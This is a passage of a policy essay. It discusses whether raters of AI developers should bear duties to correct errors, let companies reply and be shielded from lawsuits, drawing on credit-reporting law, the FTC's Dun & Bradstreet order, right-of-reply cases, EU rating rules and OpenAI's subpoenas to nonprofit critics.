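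For now the ruling binds only Leapfrog and those acting with it. Another judge, even in the same district, is free to disagree. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit would bind federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but not the state court hearing Uthmeier's case. The Eleventh Circuit's *Notice of Court Action* (2026) set deadlines of 13 November for the hospitals' brief and 18 December for Leapfrog's reply, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely. Some other states' consumer-protection laws are harder for a rated company to use. California's unfair competition law, for example, requires a private claimant to have lost money or property.

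## The case for a legal duty to investigate and correct errors

The judge in the Leapfrog case ordered a rater to withdraw its grades. Congress chose a milder remedy for credit bureaus in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Bureaus can keep reporting on people without their permission, but they must let people see their files, dispute the contents and get mistakes corrected.

The argument for this duty starts from the power of credit reports. An unfavorable one can keep somebody from getting a mortgage or a job. Lenders pay for the reports, so a borrower who is unhappy with a bureau can't take her business elsewhere. But she can often tell at a glance whether a debt is hers, and the bureau may have no other way of finding out. A defamation suit is a poor remedy because it can take years, can cost more than the error did, and offers damages when she needs a correct report before her next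 loan application.

Some errors are unavoidable. The three national bureaus hold files on about 200 million people, according to the *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency that helps enforce the Act. Roughly 30,000 furnishers, such as banks and debt collectors, supply the data. The Act therefore requires bureaus to take reasonable care and fix mistakes quickly, rather than to be right every time.

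### One dispute, step by step

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a car loan because her credit report lists a $900 debt she has never heard of. Section 1681i, which BankersOnline's *Reinvestigations of Disputed Information* reprints, contains most of the procedure she would follow to dispute the debt.

1. The bank has to tell her that it relied on a credit report. Its notice must also explain that she can get a free copy from the bureau and dispute any errors, as the FTC told a Senate committee.
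2. She asks for her file. The bureau must show her what it holds and generally where the information came from.
3. She tells the bureau that the debt isn't hers. Within five business days, the bureau must notify the furnisher, here a debt collector, and pass on the relevant information she sent.
4. The debt collector investigates and replies, and the bureau also considers her evidence. The bureau has 30 days from receiving her dispute, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time.
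5. If the entry is wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. It can restore a deleted entry only if the debt collector certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must then tell her.
6. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau must send her the result and a revised report, under the U.S. Code (2017). It must also tell her that she can ask how it checked the debt.
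7. If the debt stays, she can add a short statement of her side, which later reports must include or accurately summarise. If the debt goes, she can have the bureau tell lenders who received her report in the past six months and employers who received it in the past two years.

The bureau can refuse to investigate a frivolous dispute, but it has to give her its reasons.

The rule that a bureau must delete entries it can't verify is important because a consumer can hardly prove that she never borrowed $900. The Act instead makes the debt collector support its claim. The drawback is that a bureau will sometimes delete a real debt because the collector lost the records or didn't bother to reply.

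### Damages, and what the bureaus get in return

Bureaus also have duties before anyone complains. Section 1681e(b) requires them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when they prepare a report. A bureau that took reasonable care is not liable for an error in the report.

Furnishers must not report information they know is wrong, and they must investigate disputes that a bureau forwards to them. Consumers can sue over a failed investigation, but only regulators can enforce the general duty to report accurately.

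A person harmed by a careless violation can recover her actual losses and legal fees. For a wilful violation, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* lets her claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court can add punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that reckless violations count as wilful.

In return, Congress protected bureaus from other lawsuits. The sponsors worried that opening the files would give consumers the evidence for thousands of libel suits. Section 1681h(e), in the U.S. Code (2024), bars consumers from suing bureaus, furnishers or users of reports for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information that the Act makes them disclose. The bar does not apply to false information supplied "with malice or willful intent to injure" the consumer. Many courts read malice here as actual malice, the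 standard from *Sullivan*.

A bureau keeps this protection against negligence and defamation claims even if it mishandles a dispute, because Congress replaced those claims with a right to sue under the Act. The immunity Congress later gave to hospital peer reviewers, by contrast, depends on how they treat the doctor under review. Greenmoss, as a business rather than a consumer, could sue Dun & Bradstreet for defamation but had no statutory right to an investigation.

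### How often credit reports are wrong

Congress asked the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports, and the main results appeared in a December 2012 study. Researchers invited people from a random list of 174,680 supplied by the credit bureaus, with proportionally more invitations going to people with low credit scores, who were less likely to reply. According to the FTC, the 1,001 people who took part reviewed 2,968 reports by phone with a researcher.

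When a participant found an error that could affect their score, a researcher drafted a dispute letter for them to sign and post. The letters didn't reveal that the senders were in a study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new copies of the disputed reports, and FICO, which produces the credit score most lenders use, recalculated the scores.

| Result | People | Share of participants |
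|---|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper loan | 52 | 5% |

Of the 129 scores that changed, nine went down, and more than half changed by less than 20 points. So errors were common and serious ones much less so, but a 5% rate among 200 million people would still affect about ten million.

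The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report after a dispute. This measure may have counted some accurate entries as errors, because a bureau must delete any entry that the furnisher fails to verify. It also surely missed a few errors, since 56 people disputed something and got no change, and another 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. The participants had expert help, and people on their own would probably find fewer errors and write worse dispute letters.

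PERC (2017), a research group that had run an earlier accuracy study with funding from the bureaus' trade association, argued for a milder reading because only 3.9% of the people invited took part and only 6.6% of the individual files had a score increase. The low response rate is a fair concern, since people who suspect an error have more reason to take part. Counting by file is less convincing, because a mortgage lender may look at all three of a borrower's reports, and one bad report can raise her interest rate.

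For its 2015 follow-up, the FTC reached 121 of the 179 people who still had an unresolved dispute. About a year after the first interviews, 37 of them accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still thought at least one entry was wrong, but half of them had given up, often because they no longer thought it mattered or didn't have the time. Forty per cent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them it was leaving the entry unchanged. Among the 56 who remembered getting a notice, 29 said it gave no explanation. These are people's memories of letters from a year earlier, so the true figures may be lower. The FTC checked the reports themselves for deleted errors, and only 2 of 202 people had a deleted entry come back.

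### Asking the same source again

The investigation is the weakest point in the procedure. When a bureau gets a dispute, it can ask the furnisher that supplied the entry whether the entry is correct, and close the case if the furnisher says yes. A furnisher that made the original mistake may well repeat it.

Jennifer Cushman was at college in Vermont when someone opened credit cards in her name and ran up about $2,400 in debt. She told Trans Union that the accounts were fraudulent. Trans Union asked the card companies whether her name, address and social security number matched the ones on the accounts. They did, because the fraudster had used her details. The clerks who did these checks earned $7.50 an hour and had to complete ten investigations an hour.

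In *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), Judge Cowen wrote for the Third Circuit that a jury could find Trans Union's investigation inadequate. A credit bureau that knows a consumer disputes an entry can't simply repeat what the source of the entry says. How much more it must do depends on whether it has reason to doubt the source and how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do. Trans Union could, for example, have asked to compare the signatures on the card applications with Cushman's.

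Bureaus now send most disputes to furnishers through an automated system, and courts have generally accepted this unless the bureau has reason to distrust the furnisher. For years the system passed on little of what consumers sent. The bureaus' trade association told the FTC that a version launched after the 2012 study lets furnishers see consumers' supporting documents and requires them to review those documents before responding.

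Courts don't expect credit bureaus to settle every dispute, because a bureau can check whether somebody paid a bill but can't hold a trial over whether she owed it. In *DeAndrade, et al v. Trans Union LLC, et al* (2008), a borrower claimed that a loan on his report was legally invalid. The First Circuit agreed with Trans Union that he was disputing the loan itself, which he should take up with the lender. The Second Circuit set a slightly different limit in *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), holding that a legal question doesn't automatically defeat a claim, but that the disputed information must be "objectively and readily verifiable".

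### Who can sue, and who enforces the Act

In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion's report said his name might match one on a Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert.

The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that most of the class members couldn't recover damages. Orrick's *Supreme Court limits class standing in FCRA suit* (2021) explains that only people who have suffered concrete harm can claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 class members to other businesses, and those people could sue over its careless procedures. The other 6,332 could not, according to JD Supra, because nobody outside TransUnion had seen their alerts. Justice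 Brett Kavanaugh compared them to the subject of a defamatory letter that was never sent. Many people who catch an error before a lender sees it therefore have no federal claim over the bureau's bad procedures.

That leaves more of the enforcement to regulators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares enforcement of the Act with the FTC, received more than three million complaints in 2024, most of them about credit reporting. The industry blames many of these on credit-repair firms that dispute accurate debts in bulk, hoping that furnishers won't answer in time. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million after finding that it had ignored documents consumers sent and let deleted errors return. It sued Experian the same month, alleging that the company's investigations were a sham.

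The CFPB's new leadership then cut back its enforcement, and federal policy shifted in the bureaus' favour. In July 2025 a judge in Texas struck down the agency's ban on including most medical debts in credit reports. In October the agency interpreted the Act as overriding many state laws on what reports can contain. These changes left the duty to investigate disputes in place.

### What the FTC demanded for businesses

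The Act protects only individuals, so AI developers can't use it to challenge a rating. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a broader right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, whoever holds it, but it doesn't protect companies either.

The FTC found another way to help businesses with errors in their credit files when it brought a complaint against Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), which had wrongly reported Greenmoss bankrupt. By 2022 D&B had files on more than 300 million businesses and other organisations. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, when a business disputed a late payment, D&B asked the supplier who had reported it to check again but passed on no new information. D&B wouldn't tell the business who the supplier was unless the supplier agreed. If a regular supplier of data didn't reply, D&B deleted the entry, then published it again when the supplier's next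 batch of data arrived.

When businesses complained, D&B's salespeople told them the only way to improve their reports was to buy CreditBuilder, a subscription that cost between $899 and $1,999 a year. D&B rejected most of the payment records that subscribers submitted. In a letter supporting the FTC's case, the CFPB's small-business lending office warned that companies that sell both reports and help with improving them have a troubling conflict of interest (CFPB, 2022).

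The FTC had no statute on business credit reports, so it used its general power over unfair practices. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the agency alleged that D&B acted unfairly by reporting incorrect information without giving businesses a reasonable way to dispute it. The legal test, which is based on injury to consumers, is the newer of the two unfairness tests from the Leapfrog case. D&B settled, so no court has decided whether the law requires a rater to run a dispute process.

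The order took effect in April 2022 and covers every business that D&B reports on, including those that never bought anything from it. The FTC reissued the order with changes in January 2026. The current dispute rules, in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, are faster but narrower than the Act's.

| | Individuals, under the Act | Businesses, under the D&B order |
|---|---|---|
| Time to investigate | 30 days, sometimes 45 | 7 business days for a name, address or operating status; 14 for public records and payment history. D&B can double either period if it needs to |
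| An entry that nobody can verify | The bureau deletes it | D&B deletes it only if it concerns payment history |
| Telling people who saw the error | Recent recipients the consumer names | Recent recipients the business names, after deletions of payment history only |
| The subject's own statement | Goes in the file | No such right |
| Who can enforce it | The consumer and regulators | The federal government |

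This order would have helped Greenmoss less than one might expect. A bankruptcy filing is a public record, so D&B would have had 14 business days to investigate, longer than the week or so it took in 1976. D&B still wouldn't have had to tell Greenmoss which subscribers had received the false report.

The order also separates facts from judgments. D&B must open its data to businesses and correct errors, but it may withhold its "proprietary or derived scores, ratings" and analyses, and businesses get no right to dispute them. Corrections must still be reflected in the scores. D&B must design products that update daily to reflect a correction within four business days, and those that update periodically to reflect it by the next issue.

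In September 2025 the government accused D&B of breaking the order. According to the FTC, the allegations concerned overcharging and false sales claims, not disputes. D&B settled for $5.7 million. In January 2026 a court ordered it to pay $4.8 million of that, and it had already paid the rest in refunds (Jax Daily Record's *Dun & Bradstreet ordered to pay $4.8 million to settle FTC complaint*). Unlike the original order, the new version requires D&B to report to the FTC if it is late updating more than 10% of disputed entries in any month. Regulators could use a figure like that to spot a failing dispute process early.

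### Which duties fit a rater of AI developers

The D&B order would be a weak precedent for forcing FLI to investigate disputes. The FTC's power over unfair practices generally doesn't reach genuine nonprofits. In the D&B case, the FTC acted for small firms that, unlike OpenAI, couldn't fight back. D&B also sells its reports privately and agreed to the order, whereas a nonprofit ordered to delete statements about a public controversy would have a good First Amendment objection.

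A rater could still adopt most of the duties voluntarily, and some would be much easier for it than for a credit bureau. FLI's summer index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, or 333 entries. Even if every company disputed ten, FLI would have 90 to check, and most of them would involve rereading a public document. FLI can't argue, as TransUnion can, that it has no time to verify each furnisher's answer. Fourteen business days should be enough to settle a question such as whether a safety framework mentions internal audit.

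Google DeepMind's survey answer does not match FLI's entry on the company's safety framework. If Google DeepMind disputed the entry, FLI would have to compare the two and say whether it had made a copying mistake or disagreed with the company. Under a standard like section 1681e(b), FLI should have done this before publication, since comparing a grading sheet with five sets of survey answers is a basic check.

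Correcting the entry would almost certainly not change the overall grade. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, so its safety-framework score would have to rise by about 1.7 (0.29 × 6) to lift the overall grade to a C+. The entry should still be corrected. In the FTC's study, 77 of the 206 people whose reports were corrected had no change in their score, but their reports became more accurate.

*Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* is also relevant when a rater borrows its evidence, as FLI did from SaferAI. If a company disputed part of that evidence, FLI would learn little by asking SaferAI whether it stood by its work, just as Trans Union would learn little by asking American Express whether Cushman's name was on the account. FLI should read the framework itself, which takes an hour or two. If FLI can't check a borrowed finding, it should at least ask its partner to investigate or tell the company how to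 contact the partner, as the D&B order provides for data that a partner holds.

A duty to correct errors is harder to apply when evidence is missing. Suppose Z.ai told FLI that it had a whistleblowing channel and that its F for governance was wrong. Z.ai shouldn't get a better grade just by saying so, just as a consumer can't get a debt removed from a credit report just by denying it if the furnisher has good records. But if Z.ai sent the policy, FLI should read it and correct the entry. FLI might reasonably also ask to publish the policy so that readers could check the new grade.

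A duty to delete any claim that nobody can verify would work badly for ratings of AI developers. A debt collector can usually drop a claim it can't support without much harm to anyone else. But the evidence about AI developers that is hardest to verify often comes from current or former employees, who may be afraid to speak again or bound by a confidentiality agreement. If a rater had to delete their accounts whenever they stopped responding, a company could remove damaging evidence by disputing it and frightening the source. It would be better for the rater to look for other support, say plainly that the claim is disputed and give it less weight. The rater should still delete a claim it no longer believes.

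No investigation can settle whether a weak whistleblowing policy deserves a D or a C. The FTC left D&B's scores out of its order, and the courts in *DeAndrade* and *Sessa* did not require credit bureaus to resolve questions they couldn't readily check. A rater can refuse to reopen a judgment for the same reason, provided it tells the company why. Some people told the FTC that they never got an explanation, and even this one would probably have been useful to them.

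A corrected fact can change a judgment, though, and FLI has no formula for recalculating grades. It would have to send the correction to the reviewers who graded that domain and ask whether they wanted to change their grades. D&B can wait to make a correction until the next issue of a periodically updated product, but FLI publishes only twice a year, so the same rule could leave a wrong grade on its website for six months.

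## The case for giving the rated company a right of reply

Correcting a rating after publication does little for people who saw the wrong grade and never looked again. A rater can ask the company to check the facts before publication, and can also print the company's answer next to the grade. Legislators have sometimes tried to make one or the other compulsory. A rater could sensibly do both voluntarily and still oppose a law requiring them.

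### Checking facts with the company

The company usually knows more about its own practices than anyone else, and it can catch errors in a draft before they do harm. Even careful raters miss things. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford team and an AI agent searched separately for public information on six AI developers. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company. It also missed information on an average of 8, and an expert had to weed out irrelevant material it returned.

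A check can also help the rater in court, as it did when Compuware sued Moody's, unless the rater ignores good evidence of an error.

The main worry is that a company that knows a bad grade is coming can pressure the rater by complaining to its funders, briefing journalists first or threatening to sue. American judges very rarely block a publication in advance, but a small nonprofit might still soften its wording after a letter from a large law firm. Most of this danger comes from showing the company its grade, so a rater can avoid much of it by sending only the factual entries, with a short deadline and a promise to log every change.

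A fact-check can also bias a rating without any pressure. Suppose a draft score out of 100 contains ten one-point mistakes about a company, five that lower its score and five that raise it. The company points out only the five that lower it, and the rater corrects them. The draft score was right overall, but the published score is five points too high. To counter this, a rater could ask outside researchers or former employees to look for mistakes in the company's favour. It could also apply what it learns from one company's complaint to the ratings of all the other companies.

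FLI could let companies check their entries without delaying the ratings much. If it had sent each company its 37 entries on 3 June, when it sent the evidence to its reviewers, and allowed a week for corrections, the replies would probably have arrived while the reviewers were still grading.

### Printing the company's answer

Checking facts can't settle a dispute like Mistral's with FLI over open models, but if FLI publishes Mistral's argument, readers can judge it for themselves. The rater doesn't have to agree with the company's reply or change the grade. Credit bureaus already have to include a consumer's statement about a disputed debt.

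FLI publishes companies' survey answers, but the companies write them before they know what the reviewers will criticise. Stanford's 2025 reports come closer to a real reply because they include companies' reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's only explanation was that the information was proprietary. Google was more specific, saying that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. Google still got no point for an undisclosed figure, but readers who think that secrecy is justified can discount the zero.

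Publishing a company's reply has drawbacks. The company may fill the space with public relations or claims that nobody can check, so the rater should limit the reply's length and be free to respond. If the reply defames someone else, such as a whistleblower, the rater could face a legal claim for repeating it. People who see only the scorecard won't see the reply.

English law gives publishers a further reason to ask the rated company for a reply. The Defamation Act 2013 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. In judging whether that belief was reasonable, courts often consider whether the publisher asked the claimant for comment and reported the gist of the reply. A rater that can't prove its facts may therefore still have a defence if it asked for the company's reply and reported it fairly.

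### Three editions of the Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best example in AI of a rating that companies can contest. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and two researchers independently score every company before the company sees the result. The process changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public information found by the team | Reports written by the developers, which could include new information | Developers' own reports for 7 companies, team-written reports for 6 |
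| Participation | The team scored 10 companies, and all 10 replied to their draft scores | 14 of the 19 developers contacted submitted reports | 7 of the 23 developers contacted submitted reports |
| Time to respond to draft scores | Two business weeks | Several weeks of emails and video meetings | One week for a first response, then further exchanges |
| What companies contested or changed | 8 companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each | New information on an average of 16.6 indicators over the whole process | Clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 indicators |
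| Average rise in score | 1.25 points for the 8 that contested | 14.2 points from new information over the whole process | 9.71 points after companies responded to draft scores |

The 2023 figures are the most useful for judging accuracy, because companies could rely only on information that was public by 15 September that year. A successful challenge therefore meant the team had missed or misread something. Together, the eight companies contested about 70 scores and gained about ten points, or one for every seven challenges. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), many challenges came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, and the team tightened its definitions in response. But the team was judging complaints about its own work and promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the other challenges because they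 were weak or because it was reluctant to change its mind.

The larger rises in later years don't mean that the team had become less accurate, because in 2024 it asked developers to write reports themselves so that it would miss less and search less. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) counted 233 pieces of information that companies had not previously made public. The developer Writer, for example, revealed the carbon emissions from building its model. New information accounted for about a quarter of the average score of 58. The paper gives no separate figure for how far scores moved once companies had seen them.

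That is a fair way to run a transparency index, since it grades companies on what they publish. A safety rater needs a stricter rule. If a company responds to a draft by proving that it already had a whistleblowing policy, the rater should count the policy, even if it was secret until then. If the company adopts the policy after seeing the draft, the rater should note the change but not give credit for it until the next edition. Otherwise, companies that saw a draft could raise their grades before publication, while the others had to wait.

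In 2024, developers could also avoid a score by not submitting a report. Five submitted none and went unrated, including Cohere and Inflection, which the team had rated the year before. In 2025 the team partly addressed this by writing reports on six companies that had not submitted their own. It sent all thirteen companies their draft scores, and Anthropic and DeepSeek responded even though they had not written reports.

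Companies whose reports the team wrote scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own. Part of the gap must come from effort, because an outsider can't find a fact that a company has never published. But the companies that cooperate also seem to be more open to begin with. On six indicators that any outsider could check, such as whether the company has released its model's weights, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

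Checking individual scores won't catch every mistake in the final text. The 2025 paper gives Anthropic 46 points in one place and 43 in another, and gives Meta both 31 and 28. The higher figures fit the overall average, so the lower ones are probably left over from a draft. The team had sent companies the finished reports to validate, but shared the wider release materials only as a courtesy, a few days before publication.

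### The EleutherAI critique

The first edition drew a detailed attack within days. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, argued that the index mostly measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They published it on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models. The critics disclosed that they had an interest in the result, since they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the rated models, or belonged to institutions that had.

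BLOOMZ came from BigScience, an open research collaboration, but the index listed it under Hugging Face, the company that led the project, and gave it 53 points. The critics rescored it at 85. Some of the difference came from alleged errors of fact. They said the index had marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, although the model's research paper did. They also said the index gave no credit for details of the training data that the model's documentation linked to.

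Other complaints were about judgment. The critics thought more than ten questions made no sense for a freely downloadable model, including how many people it affects. Hugging Face can't know who uses a model that anyone can copy. The critics also objected that the index barely rewarded releasing a model's weights, the numbers that allow others to run and study it.

The Stanford team replied to some of this in correspondence, which the critics quoted. The team said it would give points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny something that plainly didn't apply to them. The team also listed six indicators on which a developer that releases its weights scores. The critics answered that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The exchange also exposed a mistake in the critique, which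 had overlooked the point awarded for full access to a model. EleutherAI corrected the post and said it regretted the oversight.

Hugging Face was among the companies that had contested their scores before publication, so the alleged errors could have been caught then. They may have been missed because only four of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors were affiliated with Hugging Face. A rater that sends a draft to a company's leadership may not reach the people who know the answer. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale, since the staff who reply to surveys are rarely the ones who test models.

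The critics also asked the team to publish how scores changed during the company review, with the arguments for each change and the name of whoever approved it. The report did give the average size of the changes, contrary to the critics' claim, but it left out the arguments. A public log would probably be the best protection against private pressure from companies, and a company that gets a score changed with good evidence has no reason to hide it.

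Later editions addressed several of the complaints. Having developers write their own reports reduced the risk that raters would miss a document. Under the 2025 indicators, a developer gets credit if it says it lacks a piece of information and names the supplier that has it, which helps small companies that rent computing power. Wan and colleagues thank Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, for reviewing the new indicators. These changes don't prove that BLOOMZ deserved 85, and some disagreement about what transparency means will remain.

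### Forcing a publisher to print a reply

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials against Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union who was running for the Florida legislature. A 1913 state law required any newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply, free of charge and just as prominently. The *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's replies, and he sued.

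Tornillo's side argued that because most cities had only one or two newspapers left, a person attacked by the local paper had no comparable way to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this was a real concern but unanimously struck down the law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). It reasoned that a paper that had to give up space whenever it criticised a candidate might avoid controversy, so voters would learn less. It also held that the government can't take over an editor's decision about what to publish, even if printing a reply cost nothing.

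Five years before *Tornillo*, in *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Court had let the government require broadcasters to give airtime to people they attacked, because radio frequencies were scarce. That reasoning doesn't apply to a website. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court relied on *Tornillo* to explain why states generally can't override how social-media platforms choose the posts in their main feeds.

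A law that made FLI print Mistral's answer would therefore almost certainly fail. A law that made FLI show Mistral a draft is a closer question, since FLI would still decide every word it published. But it would delay speech on a public issue and give Mistral time to apply pressure, so a judge would probably be sceptical. Justice William Brennan noted in *Tornillo* that the decision did not address laws that let people demand a retraction after proving a defamatory falsehood. Such a law would not apply to opinions, but a company would have to win its case before it could demand a retraction.

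France's press law of 1881 gives anyone named in a periodical a right to reply, and a 2004 law extended the right to websites. The person doesn't have to prove that the original statement was false. SaferAI is based in France, so a company it rates could probably demand that it publish a reply.

### Europe's notice rules for commercial raters

The European Union requires credit rating agencies to check their facts with the companies they rate. Under its 2009 regulation, an agency had to tell the company its rating and the main reasons at least 12 hours before publication, so that the company could point out factual errors. In 2013 the EU extended this period, which could pass overnight, to a full working day and required the agency to give notice during the company's working hours. The rule also covers companies that never asked for a rating.

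The agency has to listen to the company's reply but doesn't have to change anything. The EU also treats an unpublished rating as inside information, so somebody who learns of a downgrade early can't legally trade on it. AI safety grades rarely move markets the same way, but a rater that sends drafts to listed companies should at least ask them to keep the grades confidential.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) applies the same idea to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to judge how companies treat the environment and their workers, among other things. According to *Application of two working day notification period* (2025), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the raters, a rater must notify the company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating on or after 2 July 2026. If it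 updates an older rating after that date, it should let the company check the facts at least once.

Two days is enough to spot a wrong date or a missing policy, though a company with hundreds of data points to check may struggle to find the right staff in time. The short deadline also limits lobbying. Stanford's longer timetable produced better evidence, but it took months of exchanges with companies, which a firm that rates thousands of them couldn't manage.

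The ESG regulation is aimed at firms that issue ESG ratings professionally, so it probably doesn't cover a nonprofit that publishes free AI safety grades. European judges have been wary of a general requirement to warn people before publishing about them. In *Mosley v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights refused to make newspapers notify people before exposing their private lives, partly because such a requirement would discourage serious journalism.

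### The American fight over proxy advisers

Proxy advisers tell investors how to vote at company meetings, for example on directors or executive pay. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Executives complain that a recommendation based on a mistake can change the result of a vote before the company has time to answer. The advisers and many of their clients reply that investors are paying for an independent view, and that companies already have many ways to reach their own shareholders.

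In November 2019 the SEC proposed that advisers let companies review the advice for three or five business days before clients saw it, depending on how early the company had filed its own voting documents. Investors objected that this would delay the advice and invite lobbying. The final rules of July 2020 dropped the advance review. They instead required an adviser to make its advice available to the company no later than to clients, and to give clients a way to learn of the company's written response before the vote. Advisers also had to disclose conflicts of interest.

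The SEC thus replaced a fact-check with a right to answer, which reduced the risk of pressure but meant that clients could see an error before the company did. Under new leadership, the SEC announced in 2021 that it would not enforce the conditions while it reconsidered them. In July 2022 it repealed the duties to share advice with companies and alert clients to their responses, saying that even these milder duties might harm the speed and independence of the advice. It kept the rule on conflicts of interest.

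Business groups sued over the repeal, and two federal appeals courts disagreed in 2024. The Fifth Circuit struck down the repeal because the SEC had not properly explained why it now feared harms it had dismissed two years earlier. The Sixth Circuit found the explanation adequate. Neither court decided whether forcing an adviser to share its work is wise or constitutional.

ISS had meanwhile challenged the SEC's authority to make the rules, which depended on treating voting advice as "solicitation", the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes. A federal judge in Washington ruled for ISS in February 2024, and the D.C. Circuit agreed on 1 July 2025. The appeals court reasoned that an adviser who answers a client's request for a recommendation isn't soliciting the client's vote. The 2020 conditions applied only to solicitation, so after the decision they covered almost nothing. The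 court based its decision on the wording of a 1934 statute and did not need to rule on the First Amendment.

A Texas law due to take effect on 1 September 2025 required proxy advisers to declare that their advice was not solely in shareholders' financial interest if it took account of environmental, social or other factors that Texas considered nonfinancial. They had to give the declaration to their clients, send a copy to the company concerned and post it on their own websites. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that Texas was making them condemn their own work because it disliked their views. On 29 August, Judge Alan Albright temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law against either firm.

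The Texas law gives companies something like advance notice of a dispute, but unlike a right of reply, it makes the rater present the state's criticism as its own. A similar law for AI could require FLI to label its grades as ideological whenever it factored in risks from superhuman systems. Such a label would be hard to defend as a neutral correction of fact, because the rater and its critics disagree about whether those risks should count.

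Political pressure on the advisers continued after the Texas ruling. In October 2025 Glass Lewis said it would stop offering its standard voting recommendations in 2027 and help clients apply their own policies instead. In November Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, sued both firms under the state's consumer-protection and antitrust laws. On 11 December President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and consider making more of them register as investment advisers. He also asked the FTC to examine whether proxy advisers had competed unfairly or deceived investors.

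## The case for shielding raters from lawsuits and subpoenas

In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. A rater can therefore win a case and still go broke, and a rich company can hurt a small critic with a lawsuit it expects to lose. The opinion defence doesn't solve this, because the rater has to pay lawyers until a judge accepts it. Supporters of shielding raters think legal fees threaten honest ratings more than damages do. They want courts to end weak cases early and make whoever brought them pay the rater's legal fees.

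Legal costs don't have to be large to deter a small rater. The Midas Project has one employee and took in less than $75,000 in 2024. At $500 an hour, 150 hours of a lawyer's time would cost more than that. A rater that small may drop a true but risky criticism without anyone outside knowing.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The best-documented example in AI comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing it. Its lawyers then sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to groups that had criticised the plan. In a federal lawsuit, either side's lawyers can usually subpoena an outsider without asking the judge.

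OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the Midas Project, FLI, Encode, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI also sent personal subpoenas to Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests his company had made to Encode, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted them. Several concerned Musk's possible role in Encode's founding, funding and campaigns. Others went much further. OpenAI wanted:

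- Encode's communications with FLI, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI or the lawsuit
- the name of every funder, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowing at AI companies, or its potential effect on OpenAI

Requests like the first could expose how a rating was made. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of FLI's reviewers, and her grades for OpenAI are confidential. If she sent FLI messages about those grades and kept them in Encode's files, a request with the same wording could cover them.

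The Midas Project had based *The OpenAI Files*, a report on OpenAI's history, partly on confidential conversations with former employees. Johnston said that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. People who fear that a company will learn their names this way are less likely to talk to a rater.

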